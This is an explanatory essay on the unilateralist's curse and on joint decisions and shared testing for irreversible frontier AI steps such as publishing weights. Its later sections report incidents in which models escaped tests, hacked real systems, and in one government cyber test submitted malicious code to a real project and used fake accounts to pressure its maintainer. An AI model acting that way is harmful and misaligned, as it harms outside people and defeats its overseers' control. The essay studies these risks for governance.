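# Shared evaluation and joint decisions on irreversible frontier AI actions

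## What goes wrong when each developer decides alone

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of its time. Some actions such a company can take are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their main effects in time to prevent serious harm. Publishing open weights is the clearest example. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once a developer has posted them, anyone can copy, run and change the model, and the developer can't recall the copies. Unless a law or an agreement requires otherwise, each developer decides whether to take such a step by its own judgment of the benefits and the danger. A joint decision procedure is any arrangement that makes the decision depend on more than one developer's judgment, whether through tests that rivals share, a pooled estimate of the risk, a vote, an industry body or a licence from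 a public authority.

Much of the case for joint procedures rests on an argument that is not specific to AI. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that when many well-meaning actors can each take a step alone, someone will take it too often, because the most optimistic actor is the one who acts. They called this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did, so that he could hunt them. The rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland. Another example is the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which perhaps four governments knew and kept secret until the staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, worked it out and published it in the late 1970s. They thought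 that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, and it is harder to judge whether they were wrong than whether Austin was.

### A model of the curse

The model has few ingredients. There are N actors and one possible action, whose true value to the common good is V\*. A negative V\* means that the action does more harm than good. Nobody knows V\*. Each actor forms an estimate equal to V\* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's error, and acts if the estimate comes out above zero. Let F(x) be the chance that an error falls below x. When V\* is negative, a single actor goes wrong with probability

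p = 1 − F(−V\*)

and the probability that at least one of the N goes wrong is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V\*)^N.

Now suppose five developers can each take the same action. Its true value is −1, and their errors in estimating that value are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The action is therefore bad by about as much as a competent assessor is usually off. A developer acts only if its error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. That rate is tolerable for a single decision-maker, but the chance that all five avoid the mistake is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, which leaves a 58% chance that at least one acts.

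The chance that at least one developer takes the action rises with the number of developers, from 29% with two to 50% with four and 82% with ten. It also depends on how bad the action is. With five developers, it is 84% when the true value is −0.5 and 11% when the value is −2, so the curse matters most for actions that are moderately bad and hard to judge. When the true value is −1, the typical developer's estimate is also −1, but the highest of five estimates averages about +0.16. The highest estimate determines whether the action happens. If the true value were +1, the action would be missed only if all five developers were too pessimistic at once, and the odds of that are about one in ten thousand.

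The model assumes that every actor wants the common good and makes unbiased estimates. Real developers also compete for customers and investors, which gives them a separate reason to act when they should not. The two problems need different remedies, because a developer that sincerely puts safety first can resist competitive pressure and still act on an estimate that is too optimistic.

### Shared error and own error

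The argument depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, which is surely false of AI companies. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas granted in a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the same paper, that real actors' information is probably not independent. Developers hire from the same small profession and read the same research, so they may all overlook a danger that the research overlooks.

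Suppose each developer's error is the sum of two parts, s + d. The shared error s is the same for all five developers, and each developer's own error d is independent of the others' own errors. The total variance stays at 1, so each developer alone still goes wrong 16% of the time. If none of the variance is shared, the chance that at least one of the five acts is 58%, as before. If half of it is shared, the chance is about 41%. If all of it is shared, the five developers always make the same mistake, so the chance is 16%, the same as with one developer.

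The curse therefore comes only from each developer's own error. A shared error moves all five estimates up or down together, so it doesn't change the gap between the most optimistic estimate and the average. With five developers, that gap averages 1.16 times the standard deviation of their own errors.

Shared error is still harmful, and arguably worse than independent error, because nobody dissents when everyone makes the same mistake. The 2013 paper treated general optimism among the actors as a separate matter, "unrelated to the curse". The optimism does have a separate source, but it compounds the curse. If all five developers overrate the action by half a unit, the chance that any given developer wrongly acts rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one does rises from 58% to 84%.

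It is uncertain how much of actual developers' error is shared and how much is specific to each company. Their common training and literature suggest that a large part is shared. But each company also knows its own unreleased models far better than its rivals' and sees test results that the others do not, which is likely to produce errors specific to that company.

### Whether people correct for it

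In principle, a careful developer could allow for all this without talking to anyone. Its choice matters only if the other four hold back, since otherwise the action happens anyway. It should therefore estimate what the action is worth assuming that it alone is in favour. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high that estimate should be when the true value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1. With two actors, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, rather than above zero, and with four actors, only if it is above 1. If the five developers in the example adopted a threshold of 1, the chance that someone takes the bad action would fall from 58% to 11%, and they would miss an action worth +1 only 3% of the time.

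People seem to be poor at this kind of reasoning. The evidence comes from auctions, where a closely related mistake is called the winner's curse. In the standard laboratory design, which Kagel and Levin introduced in 1986, an object is worth the same to every bidder, and each bidder receives a private, noisy signal of that value (described in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, 2025). The highest signal is probably an overestimate, and a larger one when there are more bidders. Bidders who ignore this pay too much when they win, and human subjects do ignore it. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) reports that the effect persists despite high stakes, public information and moderate experience, and fades only among very experienced bidders.

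Subjects show the same neglect in a second laboratory game, which involves no auction. A buyer makes one offer for a company whose owner knows its value, and the company is worth 50% more to the buyer than to the owner. Suppose its value to the owner is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the owner accepts an offer of 60, the company must be worth less than 60 to them. Its average value is then 30 to the owner and 45 to the buyer, who has paid 60. Every positive offer loses money on average for the same reason, yet subjects bid far more than they would if they reasoned correctly.

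Professional experience does not obviously help. Cohen and Li recount a 1989 experiment in which managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts as part of their job, did no better than students. The managers plausibly had rules of thumb that worked in their own trade but did not think to apply them in the laboratory. The experimenters concluded that the winner's curse should be strongest when a market is starting up and where participants come and go too quickly to learn. Decisions on irreversible AI actions look more like those conditions than like a mature market, because they are few and each concerns a model unlike the last.

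The design of a remedy depends on which reasoning error people make. On Cohen and Li's account, people may predict quite well how often others will act but fail to connect those actions with what the others know. A developer making this error expects its four rivals to hold back but doesn't treat their restraint as evidence that the action is dangerous. Cohen and Li's *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) adds that people draw better inferences from events they have observed than from events they must imagine. It draws on evidence including a voting experiment in which a change such as having people decide in turn instead of all at once substantially affects behaviour, although standard theory predicts no difference. If this carries over to developers, showing one that four rivals have looked at the action and declined it should work better than urging it to imagine that they might.

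These results may not carry over completely to AI developers. The subjects were playing for their own money, whereas the unilateralist's curse concerns people acting for the common good, and companies have committees and time to think. On the other hand, an overeager bidder bears the loss and has some chance to learn from it, while a developer that wrongly releases a dangerous model may leave others to bear most of the harm.

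### When a lone actor is worth having

One objection is that many people in history have acted alone against the prevailing opinion and been right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought they should stay secret, so a poll among them would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that such successes may simply be more memorable than the failures. They also suggest that earlier societies may have been so deferential to authority that a bias towards lone action was a useful counterweight. Neither reply shows that the balance between lone action and deference is right today, and they do not claim that it does.

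Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but points out that society often has later safeguards that catch the mistake. A researcher whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on even if rivals would not, because drug development has many later stages for finding side effects. Markets likewise depend on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless. In his view, the curse matters where such protection is missing, which happens with small probabilities of extreme harm, in under-regulated areas and with new technologies. He wrote that future AI meets all three conditions. An irreversible action lacks this protection almost entirely, since by definition no later stage can repair the damage in time.

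The 2013 version of the paper also warned that helping a group act together is a bad idea if society would prefer to keep the group divided, as with a cartel of mafia bosses. The published text dropped this warning. It is relevant to frontier developers because they are competitors, and competition law exists largely because agreements among competitors so often serve them rather than the public.

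### Remedies and the two ways they fail

Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors share their data and reasoning before judging, correct their own estimates for the unilateralist's curse, or let the group decide while keeping their own opinions. The auction evidence counts against relying on actors to correct their own estimates, which leaves sharing information and deferring to the group. Collective restraint has a precedent in science. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to halt research on recombinant DNA, and the halt held until a conference at Asilomar settled on guidelines the following February.

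The collective remedies for AI are shared testing, pooled risk estimates, voting rules, industry bodies and licensing, which legally forbids an action until a public authority permits it. Some organisations that might run them already exist.

- The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that dates from 2023 and lives on its member firms' fees. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists best practices, safety science and information sharing as its tasks, under a board of members' representatives. The members in mid-2025, on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
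- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* put its completed evaluations at more than 40 in May 2026. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described what is apparently the same centre under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, with staff reporting informally to a White House office.
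- The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Cabinet Office, studies the risks of advanced AI on behalf of governments. It was evaluating the latest generation of models in October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

A procedure can fail by false approval, letting through an action that does more harm than good, or by false refusal, blocking an action that does more good than harm. Either failure is easy to avoid if any amount of the other is acceptable. Five developers deciding alone let through the action worth −1 in 58% of cases and almost never miss one worth +1. If each has a veto, they block the action worth +1 in 58% of cases and almost never let through the one worth −1, because the most pessimistic developer now decides. Bostrom and colleagues also count this as a form of the curse, and cite the vetoes of the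 UN Security Council as an example. Averaging the five estimates would reduce both failures to about 1%, and a majority vote would reduce them to about 3%, if each developer's error were entirely its own. If all the error is shared, the five estimates are identical, and every one of these rules gets both kinds of case wrong 16% of the time.

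## Deciding which actions need a joint decision

A joint procedure takes time and gives rivals a say in one another's business, so no developer would accept one for every choice. It is worthwhile mainly when a mistake would be permanent. If a developer can reverse an action as soon as it goes wrong, the most optimistic developer can go first and the others can watch what happens.

### Four questions about a step

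It can be hard to tell whether a step is permanent, because a company may be able to stop an activity but not its effects. Four questions are enough to decide most cases.

1. Can the developer undo the step? It can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't delete copies from other people's machines.
2. Can anyone else undo it? A government may be able to cut off access, and software makers may be able to repair the flaws that a model exploits.
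3. Will someone notice the harm early enough? Undoing starts only when somebody notices. The time to notice plus the time to undo must be shorter than the time the harm takes to become serious.
4. Does the step make further steps unavoidable? Customers may come to depend on a product, or rivals may answer with a similar step of their own.

If the answer to both of the first two questions is no, the step is irreversible. If either answer is yes, it may still be irreversible in practice. Suppose a model on a company's servers has been showing its users how to attack a common piece of software. The company can shut the model down in an hour, but that doesn't help if attackers need one month to do serious damage and nobody notices the problem for two months.

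Legislators have already considered whether developers can undo a step. In July 2025, a California State Assembly committee amended an AI safety bill to require developers to say whether they could still switch off their own models if a critical incident occurred.

### What waiting is worth

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, both from 1974, explain why permanent steps deserve extra caution. They study choices such as whether to build on wilderness. Someone who preserves the land this year can still build next year, but someone who builds can't get the wilderness back. If the decision-maker will know more next year, preserving is worth more than a comparison of average outcomes suggests. Economists call this extra worth option value, and it exists even if the decision-maker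 doesn't mind risk.

Suppose a developer could publish a model's weights today. There is an 80% chance that the model is harmless, in which case publication is worth +10 to the public, and a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case publication is worth −30. On average, publishing today is worth 8 − 6 = +2. Now suppose three months of testing would show whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would cut the benefit of publication from 10 to 9. The developer would then publish only if the model was harmless, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. Publishing today would be the better choice only if the delay removed more than three-quarters of the benefit.

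The tests don't have to be very good for waiting to be the better choice. If they catch a dangerous model with probability q and never raise a false alarm, waiting is worth 1.2 + 6q, which is better than publishing today whenever q is above about 13%. If they catch nothing, waiting is worth only 1.2, which is worse than publishing today. A pause is therefore worthwhile only if somebody learns something during it and would act on it.

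The developer could instead offer the same model through its own servers. If it could then withdraw a dangerous model after harm worth −3 instead of −30, going ahead today would be worth 8 − 0.6 = 7.4, slightly better than waiting. The odds are the same as before, so the difference comes from the ability to withdraw the model.

If there is an even chance that another company publishes a comparable model during the three months, waiting is worth only 4.6, because half the time the public gets an untested model anyway. A single developer can't prevent this by waiting, which is the main reason to decide jointly on steps of this kind.

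### Seven steps, ranked

Applying the four questions to seven things that frontier developers do gives roughly the following order, starting with those that most need a joint decision. The order is a matter of judgment, and reasonable people would swap some adjacent items.

| Step | Can the developer undo it? | Can anyone else? | Will someone notice in time? | Does it force further steps? | Joint decision? |
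|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing open weights | No | No | Too late to matter | Yes, others build on the model | Yes, for new dangerous abilities |
| Using a model to build its successor | At first | At first | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, once AI does most of the work |
| Publishing a training method | No | Hardly | Possibly | Sometimes | Only for large advances |
| Keeping weights under weak security | Until a theft | Rarely | Doubtful | After a theft | A common minimum standard |
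| Using a new model internally | Usually | Partly | Doubtful | Sometimes | Not if well contained |
| Release through the company's own servers | Mostly | Yes | Usually | Some | Not if gradual |
| Starting a large training run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | No |

Releasing a model's weights is the first action to consider for a joint decision because nobody can recall them, but many irreversible actions are harmless. A model no more capable than those whose weights are already public adds little danger, and it is useful to researchers and small firms. The case for a joint decision applies only to models that would give the public a dangerous ability for the first time.

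It is harder to decide whether using a model to build its successor needs a joint decision. A developer can stop at any point, so the step is reversible in principle, but the developer might not notice a problem in time. A flaw in the model could pass into the successor through code or data that no human has read, and the successor might then help build the next model before anyone finds the flaw. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pointed out that this kind of work ranges from writing code that filters data to building a successor without human involvement, which he thinks AI can't yet do but may soon. Voting on every use of AI in research would halt ordinary work at every frontier company, so joint decisions should be reserved for uses near the fully autonomous end of that range. One way to set the threshold is to measure how much of the research AI performs, which Anthropic's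 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to report publicly.

A published training method is as hard to recall as published weights, but it ranks lower because a reader still needs computers, data and skilled staff to use it, and because most methods make little difference. Those requirements may be becoming less of a barrier. The forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) describes Plan A, a proposal for an international slowdown that would make training advances public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. The less computing a frontier model needs, the weaker that assumption becomes. Keeping advances secret is also risky. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that companies under a limit on their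 models would keep making advances they couldn't use. Someone could steal these unused advances, or a company that broke the limit could use them to catch up very quickly.

Weak security belongs on the list because, although no developer decides to have its weights stolen, it does decide to train a valuable model and how strongly to defend it. After a theft, the developer is in much the same position as a company that has published its weights, except that fewer people have copies at first and the developer may not know the copies exist. Even a careful company is exposed through its suppliers. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI #192* that in October 2026 hired or friendly hackers got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging service, through flaws in third-party software. That is some way from stealing weights, but it is still worrying. A shared minimum security standard fits this problem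 better than voting, because all developers agree that theft is bad and differ only in how much they spend to prevent it.

Internal use ranks above release to customers because far fewer outsiders examine a model that only employees use, and that model may run with its safeguards off. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI's models escaped a test in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company where developers share models. By the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its own models breached a system during safety testing, according to International Business Times' *An OpenAI Model Recently Breached Its Testing Environment, Raising Security Concerns* (2026). Neither incident depended on a release. Still, the developer can shut down a model it uses internally, and better containment would do more good than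 asking four rivals for permission.

A model released through a company's own servers is easier to withdraw, and others can force the company to withdraw it. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. James (2026), in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, reports that officials had learned of a way round the model's safeguards, which Anthropic did not consider serious, and that a Chinese group had apparently already gained access. Withdrawing a model stops further use, but users keep what they have already got from it.

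A training run comes last, since a developer can halt it at any time and delete the result. The expense of training a model creates pressure to use it once it is finished, but the dangerous uses are already higher on the list.

### Making steps easier to undo

A developer can often lower an action's place in this ranking by taking it in stages. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

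Anthropic could widen, narrow or end access under the restricted release without any rival's consent, and the organisations with early access got about two months' head start. But the length of such a head start depends on competitors, because nothing obliges a rival that reaches the same ability to be as careful. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that by the end of November Anthropic had gone further and paused the general release of new frontier models.

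The same approach works for other actions on the list. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first run the model on its own servers for some months and see how people use it. It can also put security in place before the weights exist. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment.

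The equivalent for successor-building is a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on the capabilities of future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) noted that the company calls this an experiment and that the wait could grow over time. Amodei proposes that legislation set a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen substantially.

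*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) projects that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. If developers kept to a 14-day waiting period throughout the period of rapid progress, the delay would be about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that superintelligence, a later milestone, would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two analyses use the same underlying model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation.

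By the option value argument, a delay is worthwhile if testers can find dangerous faults in that time and the developer would then hold the model back. Fourteen days may be enough to run a prepared set of tests, but it is a short time to discover a fault that nobody thought to test for.

The length also affects whether a company would wait on its own. Amodei described six weeks as a very substantial delay in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can manage 14 days by itself, but a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of its lead, and few would accept that unless their rivals had to wait as well. So staging removes the need for a joint decision only while the delay is short enough for a company to accept alone.

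### What should set the procedure off

Someone also has to decide which models and companies the list covers. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, directs the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions each year, using criteria that are sensible for any trigger. Under the criteria in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a developer should be able to tell before training or deployment whether the definition covers it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer.

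Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, seems to fit these criteria well because it is a single number that developers plan in advance. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million.

A disclosure in December 2026 weakened the case for this trigger. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records. The California law still covers Anthropic if it has trained even one model above that line, and one participant in the backslashN discussion noted that the largest Claude models may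 well be above it. But duties that attach to each frontier model, such as publishing a report when deploying one, don't apply to a model below the line, however capable it is. The disclosure is also evidence against the claim that outsiders can verify compute. The same participant, who follows such figures closely, had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for a series of Claude models that now appears to have used less than a third of that.

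Lowering the line would help for a while. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. Moving the line from 10^26 to 10^25 would delay the point at which a given capability falls below it by about two years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and by one year if it falls tenfold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10^25 line would burden smaller developers and so favour richer ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times above that line. Given Kaplan's disclosure, that gap looks much too large for most Claude models, though the concern about small firms remains.

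Measured capability is closer to what matters. A Frontier Model Forum technical report describes how some developers already name in advance the abilities they would treat as intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons. But nobody can measure a model before it exists, so a capability trigger can govern a release but not the start of a training run. Such a trigger also depends on tests that developers can dispute.

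OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed an intermediate option in which developers would agree not to push pretraining loss below set limits until they could understand and monitor their models better. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but pointed out that this loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. Loss can also change at a different rate from capability. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early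 2026 than in the preceding years, but measured capabilities did not speed up to match. Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, whose measured loss would be infinite. They still support the proposal as one component among several.

The remaining option is to base the trigger on the type of action, such as publishing weights or using a new model to develop its successor. A developer always knows in advance whether it is about to take such an action. Outsiders can see when weights are published, but they can't see internal use without inspectors. Used alone, this trigger would apply to every student who posts a small model. The most workable arrangement is probably to base the procedure on the type of action, exempt models that show no dangerous capability, and keep a compute threshold, updated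 every year, as a rough screen for who has to run the capability tests.

### Too long a list, or too short

Requiring joint decisions on a long list of actions produces many false refusals. Suppose the five developers from the earlier example, whose errors are independent, submit 100 steps a year, of which 98 are worth +1 and two are worth −1. If each developer has a veto, they will block about 57 good steps and stop roughly one bad step that would otherwise have gone ahead. A majority vote would block about three good steps. A long list also leaves assessors less time for each action and gives competitors more occasions to discuss one another's plans.

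When the list of actions that need a joint decision is short, its failures are harder to notice. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, later asked the state to strengthen it.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe an evidence dilemma in which rules that come too early may entrench bad policy and rules that come too late leave people exposed. Waiting for evidence is reasonable for most steps in the ranking, because a legislature can add a reporting duty after a hack and it will cover the next incident. But a rule passed after model weights have spread can't bring them back. The list of actions that need a joint decision should therefore err toward including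 steps that no one can undo and toward leaving out the rest.

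## Testing models in common before release

Developers can't sensibly vote on whether a model would give the public a dangerous new ability unless someone has measured what it can do. Each developer tests its own models, but its rivals have little reason to trust the results. Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. If an outsider does it, every developer can work from the same evidence. The American and British governments already run such tests, and some outside assessors now work inside a developer.

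### How a government test works

Developers voluntarily sign an agreement before their models are tested. CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed with its predecessor in August 2024. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, the centre has since renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the current administration's directives. CAISI can test open-weight models without an agreement, and in 2025 it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on developers' consent, and in 2026 it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

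The developer then gives the testers access to the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Testers study the model without safeguards to learn what it can do, and with safeguards to learn how hard it is for a user to get at those abilities. A decision about open weights should rest mainly on the test without safeguards, because people who have a copy of a model can usually remove its safeguards.

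Specialists from other parts of the US government may test models alongside CAISI's staff, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The testers share their findings with the developer and officials. The public learns much less, since some of the models CAISI has evaluated remain unreleased.

The developer then decides what to do about the findings. NIST's announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that disagrees with the testers can release the model anyway. This was still the case in November 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed testing and auditing as a principle for future legislation.

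### The UK institute's hardest network

AISI measures models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for attack practice. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results on the hardest of them.

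Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates a company network with stronger defences. Unlike most ranges, it has no weakness planted for the attacker to find. It was meant to test whether a model could find its own way into a network whose security design had already passed a review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

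Twelve successes in 12 attempts is strong evidence that the model usually succeeds on this network. If its true success rate were below 78%, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time. The result is weaker evidence about real companies, because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the models a head start. The public version of the model also has its safeguards on.

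The result surprised the institute, which had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A test that every new model completes can no longer be used to distinguish between them, and this range may have reached that point within eight months of the first success on a far easier network. AISI had not yet run Zero Energy on other companies' models, so five developers deciding together would have had a result for only one of them.

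### A test that reached real people

In its July 2026 test, the institute gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and deliberately left the internet connected, which was their normal practice at the time. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

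Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that the institute catalogued, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs as out of bounds. In the worst of them, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute found no real-world harm.

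The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July, and the institute contained the incident within about an hour. But the activity had started on 25 July, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded the National Cyber Security Center, said that this incident and earlier ones at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had different causes, but that in every case nobody was monitoring the test. The institute has since tightened its monitoring and containment, and its cyber tests no longer have internet access by default.

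A shared tester handles the most dangerous version of every developer's newest model, so its security needs to be at least as good as the developers'. The July test also showed that a model already in use would attack outsiders to complete an assigned task, which a score for hacking ability would not have shown.

### Rivals testing each other

A developer could also ask a competitor to do the testing. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. Both published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most respects, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini declined far less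 often but made more errors.

The exercise showed that competitors could examine each other's models and publish unflattering findings. A rival is also well qualified to test a model and has an incentive to look hard for flaws. But these models were already on the market, so no release depended on the outcome. Before a release, the same arrangement would give a competitor an early look at a product and an incentive to exaggerate its dangers.

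An independent assessor avoids that conflict. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the assessment, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR had access to internal models, including their written reasoning. According to METR, each company received a private report and approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public one, but had no editorial control. Of the exercises described here, this comes closest to a common test, because one assessor assessed four rivals on the same questions at the same time.

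### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September 2026, and the White House accord on superintelligence has since asked for similar audits across the industry. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work under this arrangement. The six team members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

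A short test of a finished model shows how it behaves on the tasks the testers thought to set. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that an embedded evaluator can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and use it, and question the staff. This matters most when a company uses a model internally or builds a successor, because there may be no release to test before. An embedded evaluator can also check whether the company is keeping its promises.

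In its first assessment on this scale, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for more than 11 weeks, holding some 15 interviews and taking no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). By their estimate, the scores of Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Testing a finished model could not have produced this estimate, which depended on internal data about unreleased models, staffing and computing. Lorica pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

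Involving an outsider can also expose mistakes that a company has missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cyber tests for cases in which Claude broke into real systems, and found three. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had overlooked. One of those transcripts contained a fourth case, which Anthropic describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

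Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is independent enough, arguing that it has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke its access at will, and that its social ties to AI companies would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties of this kind and that it shares a building with employees of AI companies. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a public authority that a bank can't send away. The objection seems right about METR's lack of authority but is less persuasive about its candour, because METR's published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

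### What a common test does to the curse

Return to the five developers who are considering an action worth −1, with independent errors of standard deviation 1. Now let all five see the result of one common test, which measures the action's value with an error of its own, t, also of standard deviation 1. The test is therefore as accurate as one developer's judgment, and each developer sensibly takes the average of the test result and its own estimate. Developer i's new estimate is

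−1 + t/2 + dᵢ/2

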